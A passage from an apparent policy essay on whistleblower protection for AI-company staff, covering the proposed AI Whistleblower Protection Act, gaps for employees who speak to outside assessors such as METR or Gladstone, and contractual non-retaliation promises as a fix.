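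The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill part of this gap. The bill covers reports of violations of federal law, failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers from AI, and security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology. Several sources in the 2024 Gladstone report described such security weaknesses. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, staff could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites the backing of 22 groups as a sign of momentum, but LegisLetter listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026.

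None of these three measures clearly protects an employee who speaks to a private assessor such as METR or a government contractor such as Gladstone. Writing a report for the State Department does not make a contractor a federal authority, even if the department later reads the employee's statements. A federal agency that wants such testimony could appoint an official to receive statements directly and pass them to the contractor. A safety tester in California who wrote to that official about a catastrophic risk would have a much stronger claim to protection under SB 53.

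A company that invites an assessor in can provide the missing protection by contract. It could promise each employee in writing not to retaliate or enforce confidentiality or non-disparagement terms over anything the employee tells the assessor. The employee should be able to enforce the promise herself, because an assessor who depends on the company for access may hesitate to sue it. If the company refuses, the assessor should tell interviewees before the interview that the law may not protect them, and give them the addresses of authorities they can safely report to.
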